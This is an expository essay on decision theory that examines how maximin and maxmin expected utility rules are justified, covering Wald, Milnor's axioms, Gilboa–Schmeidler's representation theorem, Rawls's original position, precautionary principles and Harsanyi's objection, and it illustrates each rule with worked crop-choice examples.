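# Why plan for the worst case? Justifications for maximin rules in sequential decisions

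## Worst-case rules and the problems they are meant for

A maximin rule ranks options by their worst possible results and chooses the one whose worst result is best. It is meant for choices where the result of each option depends on facts the chooser does not know. When the results are losses instead of gains, the same rule is called minimax, because it makes the largest possible loss as small as possible. Statisticians, economists, engineers and philosophers use versions of it, mostly for problems in which people can list what might happen but have no good way to assign probabilities. This situation is usually called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. It is narrower than complete ignorance. In the cases discussed in *‘We simply do not know’*, for instance, people can define the outcomes and lack only the probabilities.

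### One choice under four rules

Suppose a farmer must choose which of three crops to sow before she knows the season's weather. The entries below are utilities, which measure how good each result is for her. A step from 3 to 6 counts as much as a step from 0 to 3.

| | Dry season | Normal season | Wet season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millet | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Maize | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Rice | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Let $u(a,s)$ be the utility of act $a$ in state $s$. Decision theorists call an act's lowest utility across states, $\min_s u(a,s)$, its security level. The maximin rule is to choose the act with the highest security level. The security levels here are 3, 1 and 0, so she sows millet.

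Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, starts from a different number. The regret of an act in a state is its shortfall from the best act for that state,

$$r(a,s) = \max_b u(b,s) - u(a,s),$$

and the rule is to make the largest regret as small as possible. Millet is the right crop in a dry year, but in a wet one it falls 7 short of rice. Rice falls 6 short of maize in a normal year. Maize is never more than 5 short of the best crop, so the farmer who minimises her maximum regret sows maize.

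The economist Leonid Hurwicz thought it unreasonable to look only at the worst case. His rule scores each act by a fixed weighted average of its best and worst results,

$$H_\lambda(a) = \lambda \max_s u(a,s) + (1-\lambda)\min_s u(a,s),$$

with the weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 1/2$ rice wins easily.

Expected utility ranks acts by $\sum_s P(s)\,u(a,s)$, which requires a probability $P(s)$ for each state $s$. If the farmer treats the three seasons as equally likely, she sows maize under this rule.

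| | Worst payoff | Largest regret | Hurwicz score, $\lambda = 1/2$ | Expected utility, equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millet | **3** | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Maize | 1 | **5** | 3.5 | **4** |
| Rice | 0 | 6 | **5** | 3.33 |

So each of the three crops is the right choice under some rule. The last two columns also depend on numbers the farmer has to supply. With probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for dry, normal and wet, millet has the highest expected utility, and with 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 rice does. The Hurwicz rule, which is the same as maximin at $\lambda = 0$, selects millet for $\lambda$ below 0.3 and rice above it. It never selects maize, because it considers only each crop's best and worst results, and maize's main advantage is that it does nearly as well in a wet year as in a normal one. Pettigrew (2021), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, makes a similar case against the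 Hurwicz rule and answers it with a more general rule that gives a weight to every rank, from the best result down to the worst.

Maximin requires less information from the farmer than its rivals do. She needs no probabilities, no weight, and no scale on which differences between results are meaningful, because ordering the results from worse to better is enough to identify the best worst result. But maximin ignores most of the table. It ranks two acts with the same worst result equally even if one of them is better in every other state, and Pettigrew notes that its defenders have to rule out the inferior act by a separate condition.

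### Worst state and worst expectation

The name "maximin" covers two rules that are easy to run together. The rule that leads to millet compares worst states:

$$\max_a \min_s u(a,s).$$

The other compares worst expected utilities over a set $C$ of probability distributions:

$$\max_a \min_{P \in C} \sum_s P(s)\,u(a,s).$$

This second rule is maxmin expected utility, and $C$ is a credal set, which is a closed, convex set of distributions that represents uncertainty the farmer cannot reduce to a single distribution. Closed means that the set includes its boundary, so it has a worst member. Convex means that the set includes every mixture of any two of its members. Adding these mixtures never lowers an act's minimum expected utility, because the act's expected utility under a mixture is an average of its expected utilities under the distributions being mixed.

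Suppose the farmer trusts a forecast that the chance of a dry season is at most 1 in 5, and knows nothing else. Her credal set then contains every distribution consistent with the forecast. Millet still yields 3 under all of them. For maize, the worst distribution puts 0.2 on dry and 0.8 on wet, which gives an expected utility of $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 5 = 4.2$. Rice can still yield 0, because the forecast allows a season that is certain to be normal. She now sows maize, although she still assumes the worst about whatever the forecast leaves open.

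The first rule is the special case of the second in which every distribution is allowed. An average of utilities cannot be lower than the smallest of them, and it equals the smallest when all the probability is on the worst state, so the two minima agree. If the credal set has only one member, the second rule reduces to ordinary expected utility. The farmer's case can fall between these extremes. If she caps the chance of a dry season at $\delta$, the minimum expected utility of maize is $5 - 4\delta$, which is higher than millet's whenever $\delta$ is below one half.

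How cautious a maxmin agent is therefore depends at least as much on the set as on the rule. The objection that worst-case reasoning gives remote disasters too much influence over decisions is strong against the first formula but may be very weak against the second when the set is narrow. Conversely, a good argument for maxmin expected utility over a modest set of distributions does not justify considering only the worst state.

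*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes ambiguity aversion, which is deciding pessimistically because one has no sharp probabilities, from risk avoidance, which is giving worse outcomes extra weight even when one has sharp probabilities. Suppose a perfectly reliable source tells the farmer that the three seasons are equally likely. If ambiguity was her only reason for sowing millet, she switches to maize. If she still sows millet, the missing probabilities were not her reason. Maxmin expected utility expresses only ambiguity aversion, since its pessimism disappears once the set contains only one probability distribution.

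### Decisions that come in steps

The farmer chooses once, whereas in a sequential problem an agent acts repeatedly and can use what it observes after each action to choose the next. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the standard picture from the field of machine learning that studies such problems, in which an agent's policy selects its actions and an environment responds to them.

In more detail, a history is the record so far of actions and observations, $h_t = a_0 o_0 \ldots a_{t-1} o_{t-1}$. A policy $\pi$ is a complete plan: for every history that could arise it fixes the next action, or the probabilities with which to draw one. An environment $\mu$ gives the probability of each next observation, given the history and the action just taken. A policy and an environment together determine how likely every possible history is, since one can multiply along it step by step:

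$$\Pr(h_T) = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\,\mu(o_t \mid h_t, a_t).$$

If each step brings a reward $r_t$, the agent also needs a way to add rewards up over time. The usual one is discounting, which multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The value of a policy in an environment is then

$$V(\pi,\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\mu}\Big[(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

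The factor $1-\gamma$ only rescales the total, so that a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as an immediate one. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the agent gives more weight to later rewards, and the sum stays finite as long as the rewards are bounded.

One way to apply a worst-case rule here is to treat the whole problem as one large table, with a row for each policy and a column for each environment in a set $M$ of candidates. The agent picks its policy before anything happens:

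$$\max_\pi \min_{\mu \in M} V(\pi,\mu).$$

This is in principle the same problem as the farmer's, but the table becomes enormous as the number of steps grows. With two actions and two observations, there are 128 deterministic plans for three steps and more than two billion for five.

The alternative is to choose afresh at each step, working backwards from the end. Let $C(h,a)$ be the set of distributions over the next observation $o$ that the agent considers possible after history $h$ and action $a$. The value of being at $h$ is then

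$$W(h) = \max_a \min_{P \in C(h,a)} \mathbb{E}_P\big[(1-\gamma)\,r + \gamma\,W(hao)\big],$$

with a separate worst case at every step. (Problems that list a set of possible transition probabilities for each state and action are robust Markov decision processes.)

Sometimes the two procedures come to the same thing. Sniedovich, in *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, gives the old puzzle of finding one counterfeit coin with a balance. Suppose that the counterfeit is lighter than the rest and $s$ coins are still suspect. Put $x$ of them on each pan. If one pan rises, the counterfeit is among the $x$ coins on it, and if the pans balance it is among the $s - 2x$ left on the table. The fewest weighings that suffice in the worst case are

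$$f(s) = 1 + \min_x f\big(\max(x,\, s-2x)\big), \qquad f(1) = 0,$$

which gives two weighings for nine coins and three for twenty-seven. Someone who wrote out a complete weighing plan in advance and minimised its longest branch would arrive at the same numbers, because the longest branch of a plan is simply the longest of the longest branches after the first weighing.

A worst-case expectation over a credal set cannot always be split into step-by-step calculations. An agent that evaluates a whole policy must use the same worst-case environment for every branch, whereas an agent that evaluates step by step can use a different worst-case distribution on each branch, including combinations that no single candidate environment contains. The best action can therefore differ between the two methods, and an agent that adopted the best overall plan may find, halfway through, that another action is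 now best by its own rule. A plan is dynamically consistent if it stays best as its later steps come due. An agent that maximises expected utility with a single distribution, and updates it by Bayes' rule, automatically has dynamically consistent plans.

### Wald's statistical decisions

The modern rule came out of statistics. Abraham Wald began with a single approach to estimating unknown quantities and testing hypotheses. He later extended it to cover how to design an experiment and when to stop it, as well as what to conclude from it. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, uses the example of an inspector who must accept or reject a lot of manufactured goods without knowing what fraction is defective. Inspecting every unit costs too much, so the inspector can examine a few, then either decide or pay to examine more. The inspector chooses a decision function, which specifies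 for every possible record of inspections whether to stop, and then which verdict to give or what to examine next. This is a policy in the vocabulary above, and the inspector chooses it before the first observation.

Wald scores a decision function $\delta$ by its risk $r(F,\delta)$, which is the expected loss from a wrong verdict plus the expected cost of the inspections when $F$ is the true distribution of the data. The inspector knows only that $F$ belongs to some class $\Omega$. A minimax solution is a decision function whose largest risk over $\Omega$ is as small as possible. Because risk is an expectation, the rule compares worst expected losses over $\Omega$, and Wald thought that in most problems $\Omega$ would be smaller than the set of all distributions. Textbooks that attach his name to the worst-state formula make his rule look more extreme than it was, although the formula does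 fit if one calls each distribution in $\Omega$ a "state" and its risk the "payoff".

Wald also let the experimenter randomise, which can raise the guaranteed value. If the farmer with the 1-in-5 forecast draws lots to sow maize with probability 10/11 and rice with probability 1/11, her worst expected utility rises from 4.2 to about 4.55, provided the weather does not depend on the draw.

Wald gives two modest reasons for devoting so much space to minimax. It seems "a reasonable solution" when no prior distribution over $\Omega$ exists or the experimenter does not know it, and the theory of minimax solutions helps to prove theorems about which decision functions are worth considering. Wald showed that under fairly weak conditions a minimax solution is also the best response to the least favourable prior, the prior that makes the best achievable result as bad as possible. For the farmer with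 no forecast, that prior makes a dry season certain.

The origin of the idea is less clear than its usual label suggests. Sniedovich traces minimax reasoning to the eighteenth century, when Johann Heinrich Lambert stated the principle of making the largest error in a survey adjustment as small as possible. John von Neumann published his theory of two-player games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, in 1928. According to *Abraham Wald* (Schneeweiss, 2005), a paper Wald published in 1939 already contained loss, risk, Bayes and minimax solutions, though not always under those names. A biographical article hosted by the University of St Andrews reports disagreement about how much von Neumann influenced that paper, and Sniedovich points out that it never refers to game theory. Wald's 1950 book discusses the connection at length.

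### What a justification has to show

Calling maximin "a reasonable solution" is a weak justification when its choices can be so expensive. Sniedovich compares five projects to protect a public facility from natural disasters. The most thorough costs \$12 million and prevents all damage. The next most thorough costs \$6 million and prevents all damage in four of the five scenarios, but in the fifth it allows \$7 million of damage, for a total of \$13 million. Minimax selects the first project, which spends an extra \$6 million in four scenarios to save \$1 million in the fifth. The extra spending can be seen as an insurance premium, but the rule provides no way to judge whether that premium is sensible. Sniedovich concludes that maximin is essentially an ad hoc recipe and that its users must justify applying it.

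Defenders of a worst-case rule might make any of three claims. The weakest is that it is useful to know the worst outcome of each option. Hardly anyone disputes this, but it leaves open how to choose. A stronger claim is that a rational agent is permitted to choose by the rule. The strongest is that rationality requires the rule, at least in some class of problems. Pettigrew accepts at most the middle claim. He imagines one option that pays either 1 or slightly more, and another that pays either slightly less than 1 or 1,000, with no evidence about which state is actual. Maximin selects the first. He thinks choosing the second is at the very least permissible, so rationality does not require maximin here, even if it permits it.

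Someone who argues only that a worst-case rule is permissible can accept expected utility as an equally good option, but someone who argues that the rule is required has to explain what is wrong with expected utility. The justification needed also depends on the rule, since almost nobody who defends maxmin expected utility over a chosen credal set thinks that agents must prepare for the worst conceivable state. Sniedovich sees two ways to justify a worst-case rule. One is to argue case by case that options in the problem at hand should be ranked by their worst outcomes. The other is to derive the rule from axioms about preference, as Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler did in 1989.

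## The case from axioms about preference

An axiomatic argument for a decision rule starts from conditions on preference that each seem reasonable and proves that only one rule satisfies them all. Someone who dislikes the rule has to say which condition she rejects. Two such arguments lead to maximin. The older one assumes that the chooser knows nothing about which state is actual, and supports the worst-state rule. The other, which Gilboa and Schmeidler gave in the 1980s, leaves open how much she knows and supports maxmin expected utility.

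### Axioms for complete ignorance

In the RAND Corporation memorandum *Games Against Nature*, Milnor (1951) used axioms to study rules for choosing when an imagined player, Nature, picks the state. He compared the four rules that the farmer tried: maximin, minimax regret, the Hurwicz rule, and expected utility with equal odds on every state. Suppes (1955), reviewing *Decision Processes*, the 1954 book that includes Milnor's study as a chapter, reported that none of the four has every property on Milnor's list. But each rule is the only one that has all the properties in a particular part of the list.

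For maximin, that part consists of seven axioms, which Puppe and Schlag (2006) set out together in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*. The first seven rows below list these axioms, and the eighth row lists an axiom that maximin fails.

| Axiom | What it requires | Maximin | Minimax regret | Hurwicz, $\lambda > 0$ | Equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | The chooser can compare any two acts, and her preferences are transitive | yes | yes | yes | yes |
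| Symmetry | Relabelling the acts or the states changes nothing | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Domination | She prefers an act that is better in every state | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Continuity | If one act is at least as good as another all along a converging series of tables, it still is in the limit | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Row adjunction | Adding another act does not change how she ranks the old ones | yes | **no** | yes | yes |
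| Column duplication | Adding a state that copies an existing one does not change her ranking | yes | yes | yes | **no** |
| Convexity | If two acts tie, a fair coin toss between them is at least as good as either | yes | yes | **no** | yes |
| Column linearity | Adding the same amount to every act's payoff in one state does not change her ranking | **no** | yes | **no** | yes |

Row adjunction separates maximin from minimax regret, which violates it. The farmer who minimises her maximum regret sows maize. If she can also sow taro, which yields 0 in a dry season, −1 in a normal one and 12 in a wet one, the best wet-season result becomes 12 and maize's maximum regret rises to 7. Taro's is also 7, because it does badly in a normal season, while rice's is no more than 6. Adding taro therefore makes her switch from maize to rice, even though she will not sow taro. Maximin selects millet with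 or without taro.

Equal odds violates column duplication. Suppose the farmer's almanac divides the wet season into "wet with early rain" and "wet with late rain", and each crop does as well in one as in the other. With four equally likely states, maize has an expected utility of 4.25 and rice has 5, so rice replaces maize as the best crop although nobody has learned anything about the weather.

The Hurwicz rule fails convexity. Rice pays 10 in a wet season and 0 otherwise, and a hypothetical desert crop pays 10 in a dry season and 0 otherwise. At $\lambda = 1/2$ both score 5. A fair coin toss between them has an expected utility of 5 in a dry season, 0 in a normal one and 5 in a wet one, so it scores only 2.5. Convexity is appealing because the toss can only end in one of two acts that she already ranks as equally good. An optimist might answer that she liked each crop for its chance of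 a 10, and that the toss halves that chance in the season when she hoped for it. That feeling is coherent, but it is hard to see why it should guide a choice.

### How the middle of the table drops out

These axioms imply pessimism, though none of them mentions it. The proof first shows that only an act's best and worst payoffs can matter, and then that the best payoff does not.

Suppose act A yields 1 if the season is dry and 6 otherwise, while act B yields 6 if it is dry and 1 otherwise. By symmetry they tie. Now split "not dry" into normal and wet, so that the payoffs in dry, normal and wet seasons are (1, 6, 6) for A and (6, 1, 1) for B. Column duplication preserves the tie. A third act C, with payoffs (1, 6, 1), is B with the dry and normal seasons exchanged, so B and C also tie. By row adjunction, both ties still hold when all three acts are in one table, so A ties with C by transitivity.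 Maize, at (1, 6, 5), is never worse than C and never better than A, so it ties with both, even though the three have different payoffs in a wet season.

Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz turned this observation into a general theorem in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* (1972), where they set out to characterise complete ignorance, not to defend a particular rule. Maskin (1979) states the theorem exactly in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*. A rule satisfies ordering, row adjunction, symmetry, column duplication and a weak form of domination if and only if it ranks acts by their pairs of best and worst payoffs, with a higher best or a higher worst never counting against an act. The weak form of domination requires that if an act is chosen, any act at least as good in every state must be chosen too. The theorem does not determine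 how to trade the best against the worst, so it allows maximin, every Hurwicz rule, and the extreme optimist's rule of looking only at the best case. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), Hurwicz had an early version by 1951, before Milnor's chapter came out, and took his axioms from the statistician Herman Chernoff.

Convexity then settles the trade. Let $m$ be an act's worst payoff and $M$ its best, and compare three acts:

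| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d_1$ | $m$ | $\tfrac12(m+M)$ | $\tfrac12(m+M)$ |
| $d_2$ | $m$ | $m$ | $M$ |
| $d_3$ | $m$ | $M$ | $m$ |

By symmetry, $d_2$ and $d_3$ are equally good. A fair toss between them gives $d_1$, so $d_1$ is at least as good as $d_2$. The best payoff of $d_1$ is halfway between $m$ and $M$. Lowering the best payoff halfway to the worst therefore does not make an act worse, and this step can be repeated indefinitely. For maize, the best payoff falls from 6 to 3.5, then to 2.25, and on towards 1. By continuity, maize is no better than a certain payoff of 1, so it is worse than millet, which pays 3 for certain.

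The proof relies on coin tosses and on utilities that measure their value. Maskin finds this a little odd in a theory meant for people without probabilities, and he shows that neither is needed. He replaces convexity with the requirement that if two acts are both optimal, so is any act whose result in every state lies between theirs (or matches theirs where the two are equally good). Maximin still follows if there is always another outcome between any two of unequal worth.

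### Trouble with the ignorance axioms

Maskin thinks that column duplication expresses complete ignorance better than any other property on the list. If the farmer has no idea whether a dry season is more likely than a wet one, it should not matter how many kinds of wet season her almanac lists. But if the almanac splits the wet season into two kinds, a chooser who assigns equal odds to every season listed treats a wet season as twice as likely as a dry one, which looks like a claim to knowledge.

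Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, argues that this objection to equal odds proves too much. He uses steps like those that made A tie with C above, even though A pays 6 in a wet season where C pays 1 and they are the same otherwise. Choosing A gives up nothing and may gain something, so it seems irrational to be indifferent between them. Ordering, symmetry, row adjunction and column duplication therefore conflict with the principle that an act is preferable if it is better in some state and worse in none. Gustafsson keeps the principle and gives up column duplication. In his view, every plausible rule for ignorance depends on how the states are divided, and he admits he has no fully satisfactory account of the right division.

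Maximin's defenders can try to repair the rule by discarding dominated acts before they apply it. If only B and C are available, neither dominates the other and they tie. If A is added, it dominates C but not B, so C is discarded and B ranks above it. The ranking of B and C then depends on whether A is available, which violates row adjunction, the axiom that ruled out minimax regret. Another repair breaks ties in the worst payoff by comparing the next worst, and so on up, but Gustafsson notes that this rule violates column duplication. It seems that nobody can use the ignorance axioms against maximin's rivals and also keep the full dominance principle.

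Column linearity raises a different difficulty. Suppose the government pays every farmer 3 in a dry season, whatever she sowed. The worst payoff of maize rises from 1 to 4, while millet still pays 3 in a normal or wet season. Under maximin she therefore switches from millet to maize, even though the subsidy does not depend on her choice. In Maskin's statement of Milnor's theorems, adding column linearity to ordering, symmetry, domination and row adjunction leaves equal odds as the only rule. A defender of maximin can reply that the farmer wants to guarantee herself a minimum income, and that the subsidy changes which crop guarantees the most. This is reasonable for someone who already cares about the guaranteed minimum, but the axioms were supposed to justify caring about it.

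Puppe and Schlag found another kind of gap. Milnor's proof moves payoffs from one state to another, which assumes that the same payoffs are possible in every state. They consider a firm that faces either a recession or a boom, where every result in the recession is worse than any result in the boom. Suppose one act pays 0 in the recession and 20 in the boom, and another pays 1 and 10. Maximin selects the second. But a rule that ranks acts only by their worst boom result selects the first, and it satisfies all seven axioms, because the symmetry axiom cannot be used to compare a recession payoff with a boom payoff. If the payoff ranges overlap, the seven axioms and a condition that Gilboa and Schmeidler introduced again single out maximin. The gap therefore limits the argument in problems where every result in a disaster state is worse than any result in the other states, which is where people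 may most want to use it.

### A coin toss between two bets

Complete ignorance is rare. The farmer with the 1-in-5 forecast, for instance, cannot accept symmetry, since she has a reason to treat the seasons differently. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986), a working paper that became a journal article in 1989, therefore drops symmetry and column duplication. It starts from a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg proposed in 1961.

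One urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones. A second urn also contains 100 balls, each red or black, but in unknown proportion. A bet on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn pays \$100 if it wins. Many people are indifferent between red and black within each urn but prefer either bet on the first urn to either bet on the second. No single probability fits these preferences. If $p$ is the chance of drawing black from the second urn, preferring the first urn for black requires $p < 1/2$, and preferring it for red requires $1-p < 1/2$, which means $p > 1/2$.

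A credal set does fit these preferences. Suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the chooser allows any $p$ from 0.3 to 0.7. The lowest expected utility of a bet on either black or red is then 0.3, while a bet on the first urn is worth 0.5.

Now let a fair coin decide which colour she bets on in the second urn. Whether the ball is black or red, she has a one-half chance of winning, so the mixture is worth 0.5 whatever the urn holds, provided that its contents do not depend on the toss. Each bet is good where the other is bad, so mixing them is a hedge that removes her exposure to the unknown proportion. A maxmin chooser strictly prefers the mixture to either bet alone. Someone who maximises expected utility with a single $p$ and is indifferent between the two bets must also be indifferent between the mixture and either bet.

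### The representation theorem

The theorem concerns acts that assign a lottery with known chances to each state, so one can mix two acts by mixing their lotteries state by state. Four of its six axioms are routine. The chooser has a complete and transitive ranking of acts. If $f$ is better than $g$ and $g$ is better than $h$, some mixtures of $f$ and $h$ are better than $g$ and others are worse. If one act's lottery is at least as good as another's in every state, the first act is at least as good overall. The chooser is not indifferent between all acts.

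The two distinctive axioms concern mixing. Under the standard independence axiom of expected utility, if $f$ is better than $g$, then mixing each with any third act $h$ in the same proportion preserves the preference. Gilboa and Schmeidler's weaker axiom, certainty-independence, requires this only when $h$ is a constant act, one that gives the same lottery in every state. Their other axiom, uncertainty aversion, says that if $f$ and $g$ are equally good, any mixture of the two is at least as good as $f$. This extends Milnor's convexity axiom to mixtures in every proportion.

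The second urn shows why the restriction to constant acts matters. The bet on black, $f$, is worth 0.3, so a sure 0.4, $g$, is better. Mixing each half-and-half with the bet on red turns $f$ into a complete hedge worth 0.5, but turns $g$ into an act that pays 0.2 if the ball is black and 0.7 if it is red, which is worth only 0.35. The preference has reversed, so full independence fails. Mixing with a sure 0.8 instead gives 0.55 for $f$ and 0.6 for $g$, and the preference is preserved because a constant act provides no hedge. Gilboa and Schmeidler defend certainty-independence in much this way, and add that people are less likely to reverse their preferences when the mixtures involve a constant act, because these are easier to picture.

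The theorem states that a preference satisfies the axioms if and only if there is a utility function $u$ and a credal set $C$ such that

$$f \succsim g \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \min_{P\in C} \mathbb{E}_P[u(f)] \;\ge\; \min_{P\in C} \mathbb{E}_P[u(g)].$$

The preference determines $C$ uniquely, and it determines $u$ up to the choice of zero and unit.

In the proof, preferences over constant acts fix $u$ in the usual way. Every other act ties with some constant act, whose utility gives the act a score $I$. Certainty-independence implies that adding a constant $k$ to an act's utility in every state raises its score by exactly $k$, and that scaling its utilities by a positive factor scales its score by the same factor. Uncertainty aversion then gives

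$$I(a+b) \ge I(a) + I(b)$$

for any two utility profiles $a$ and $b$, so hedging may raise the total and never lowers it. From these properties and monotonicity, Gilboa and Schmeidler show that for each profile $a$ there is a probability distribution under which the expectation of $a$ equals its score, and the expectation of every other profile is at least as high as that profile's score. Collecting these distributions gives $C$, and the score of an act is its lowest expectation over the set.

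The worst-case rule therefore follows mathematically from a preference for hedging. A chooser who satisfies the axioms will act as if she were guarding against the worst distribution in some set, even if she has never thought about worst cases.

### What a chooser learns from the theorem

The theorem derives the set $C$ from the chooser's preferences and does not tie it to her evidence, so $C$ can reflect her temperament as much as her information. Suppose she values a bet on either colour from the second urn at 0.4. In her credal set, $p$ then runs from 0.4 to 0.6. She may have reason to think that the urn is roughly balanced, or she may regard every composition as possible and use the Hurwicz rule with a weight of 0.4 on the best case. Both descriptions imply the same preferences among bets on the colour of this one ball.

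Gilboa and Schmeidler allow two readings of $C$. It can be the set of priors that a chooser entertains when she knows too little to settle on one, or the set of possible distributions in a statistical problem, in which case the theorem supports Wald's criterion. The axioms alone don't justify the second reading, because an inspector who learns that the defect rate is between 1% and 5% can satisfy all of them while acting on a set that excludes 5%. Some later models start with the information, given as a set of distributions, and derive both the maxmin rule and the mapping from the information to the credal set.

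Researchers have also disagreed somewhat over what the uncertainty-aversion axiom measures. Epstein (1999) wanted a definition suited to Savage's framework, in which acts lead to outcomes rather than lotteries, because he thought that framework was usually more appropriate. Dean and Ortoleva (2012), in *Allais, Ellsberg, and Preferences for Hedging*, extended the preference for hedging to lotteries with known probabilities. Their broader axiom covers both attraction to certainty and aversion to unknown probabilities, and it leads to generalisations of maxmin expected utility. A preference for hedging is therefore weaker evidence that someone is responding to unknown probabilities than the urn example suggests.

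The more serious limitation is that the theorem is an equivalence. It describes how someone with these preferences chooses, so any reason to have the preferences must come from the axioms. Those axioms do not even require caution. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser, whose credal set has one member, also satisfies them. Full independence implies certainty-independence, and she satisfies uncertainty aversion trivially because she is indifferent between two tied acts and any mixture of them. The strict preference for known odds in Ellsberg's example excludes her, but that is an observation about what people do. The pessimism in the theorem's conclusion comes from the uncertainty-aversion axiom. If one reverses that axiom, so that mixing tied acts never helps, the same proof yields a chooser who ranks acts by their highest expected utility over $C$.

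Defenders can reply that every argument from axioms works this way. Savage's theorem also derives a probability from preferences, and it doesn't show that anyone must accept full independence. The question is then which premises are more plausible, and the defenders have a decent case. Someone who prefers a known chance of one half to an unknown one makes no obvious mistake, yet under full independence it is irrational for her to take into account that two bets offset each other. The maximin theorem also answers part of Sniedovich's complaint that worst-case rules are ad hoc, since anyone who hedges in this way and accepts the other axioms must use a worst-case rule.

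This is enough to make maxmin expected utility permissible for someone with those preferences, but it is a much less convincing argument that the rule is required. Pettigrew gives axioms for maximin, the Hurwicz rule and several forms of expected utility, and he still holds that rationality permits many attitudes to risk. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem also describes a chooser who ranks acts at a single moment, so applying it to a policy requires further axioms about how the chooser's preferences change as she learns.

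## The case from high stakes, and Harsanyi's attack on it

Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem gives no reason for caution to someone who doesn't prefer to hedge. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls argued that features of the situation can make it sensible to secure the best guaranteed minimum, even though the same policy would be foolish in other situations.

### Rawls's three conditions

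Rawls imagines people who must agree on principles for their society's basic institutions without knowing their own wealth, talents, religion or social position. He calls this hypothetical situation the original position, and he counts principles as just if rational people would agree to them there. To explain how such people might reason, he gives a table of gains and losses in hundreds of dollars:

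| | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision 1 | −7 | 8 | 12 |
| Decision 2 | −8 | 7 | 14 |
| Decision 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

Maximin selects decision 3, which never pays less than \$500. Rawls thinks the rule is plausible under three conditions, which he takes from the economist William Fellner: the chooser has no reliable way to estimate probabilities, she cares very little about anything above the minimum she can guarantee herself, and the other options have possible results she could hardly accept.

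He argues that the original position meets all three. Nobody there can estimate the chance of ending up poor or in a religious minority. Rawls's own principles guarantee equal basic liberties and a decent share of resources, so the parties have little reason to gamble for more. The rival principle of maximising average welfare might allow a majority to restrict a small minority's religious freedom if the majority gained enough from it. The agreement is also permanent, and the parties must be able to honour it however things turn out.

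Rawls's difference principle permits economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off group. People often call this maximin too, but Rawls (1974) warned in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* that the criterion for distributing goods and the rule for choosing under uncertainty are "two very different things". An argument against one need not count against the other.

Rawls never proposed the choice rule for general use. He called it a rule of thumb and gave his own counterexample, in which one option pays 0 or $n$ and the other pays $1/n$ or 1. Maximin selects the second option for every $n$. When $n$ is 1,000, this means giving up a chance at 1,000 to raise the minimum from 0 to 0.001, and Rawls agreed that at some point this becomes irrational. He answered that such trades don't arise in real social institutions.

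### A precautionary principle

Environmental policy often involves grave threats with unknown probabilities. In 1998 scientists, lawyers and policy makers met at the Wingspread Conference to define a precautionary principle for such cases. Their version, reproduced in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, calls for precautions against threats to health or the environment "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". Taken literally, it applies to almost any activity, including many precautions.

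Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower principle in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). He uses Rawls's conditions to identify when maximin is a reasonable guide, and adds that the outcomes considered must be realistic. Under this principle, a government should choose the climate policy with the best worst case if it cannot estimate the chance of a catastrophe, would give up little that it cares about by cutting emissions, and could not accept the catastrophe. If any of these conditions is not met, the principle does not apply.

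The realism requirement is essential because, without it, a critic can always imagine that the precaution itself ends in disaster, for instance that the cost of cutting emissions starts a war. But dismissing a scenario as far-fetched means judging it very improbable. Gardiner's government therefore knows something about probabilities, and a credal set may describe its position better than complete ignorance does. A small change in what counts as realistic can also change the policy, by admitting or excluding the disaster that determines it.

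A precautionary principle needs some proviso about when an increase in catastrophic risk is acceptable, because otherwise the smallest increase could outweigh any benefit. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* considers two types of proviso and argues that each violates a condition that any good rule for choosing between risky policies should satisfy. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that his principle matches our intuitions about the standard environmental cases. It proposes that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation match them better, and that these practices can't be ranked on a single scale from weak to strong.

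### The job in Chicago

The economist John Harsanyi thought that maximin was a bad rule even for the original position. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975), he asks the reader to imagine living in New York with two job offers. One is a tedious, badly paid job in the city. The other is an excellent job in Chicago, but taking it requires a flight with a very small chance of crashing. He assumes that the chance of dying soon from any other cause is zero. The worst result of staying is a poor job, and the worst result of going is death, so maximin selects the New York job however small the chance of a crash and however good the Chicago job.

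Harsanyi considers it extremely irrational to base a decision entirely on a possible misfortune, no matter how improbable it is. He argues that someone who took maximin seriously could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or marry. He adds that such a person behaves as if the worst possibility were certain or nearly so, even if she never thinks about probabilities.

Rawls can reply that the example meets only one of his three conditions, the one about intolerable outcomes. Accident records give reliable estimates of the danger of flying, and the New York job is hardly a satisfactory minimum when the Chicago job is worth much more. Rawls later wrote that recommending maximin for every choice under uncertainty would simply be irrational, and that he and Harsanyi had never disagreed about this.

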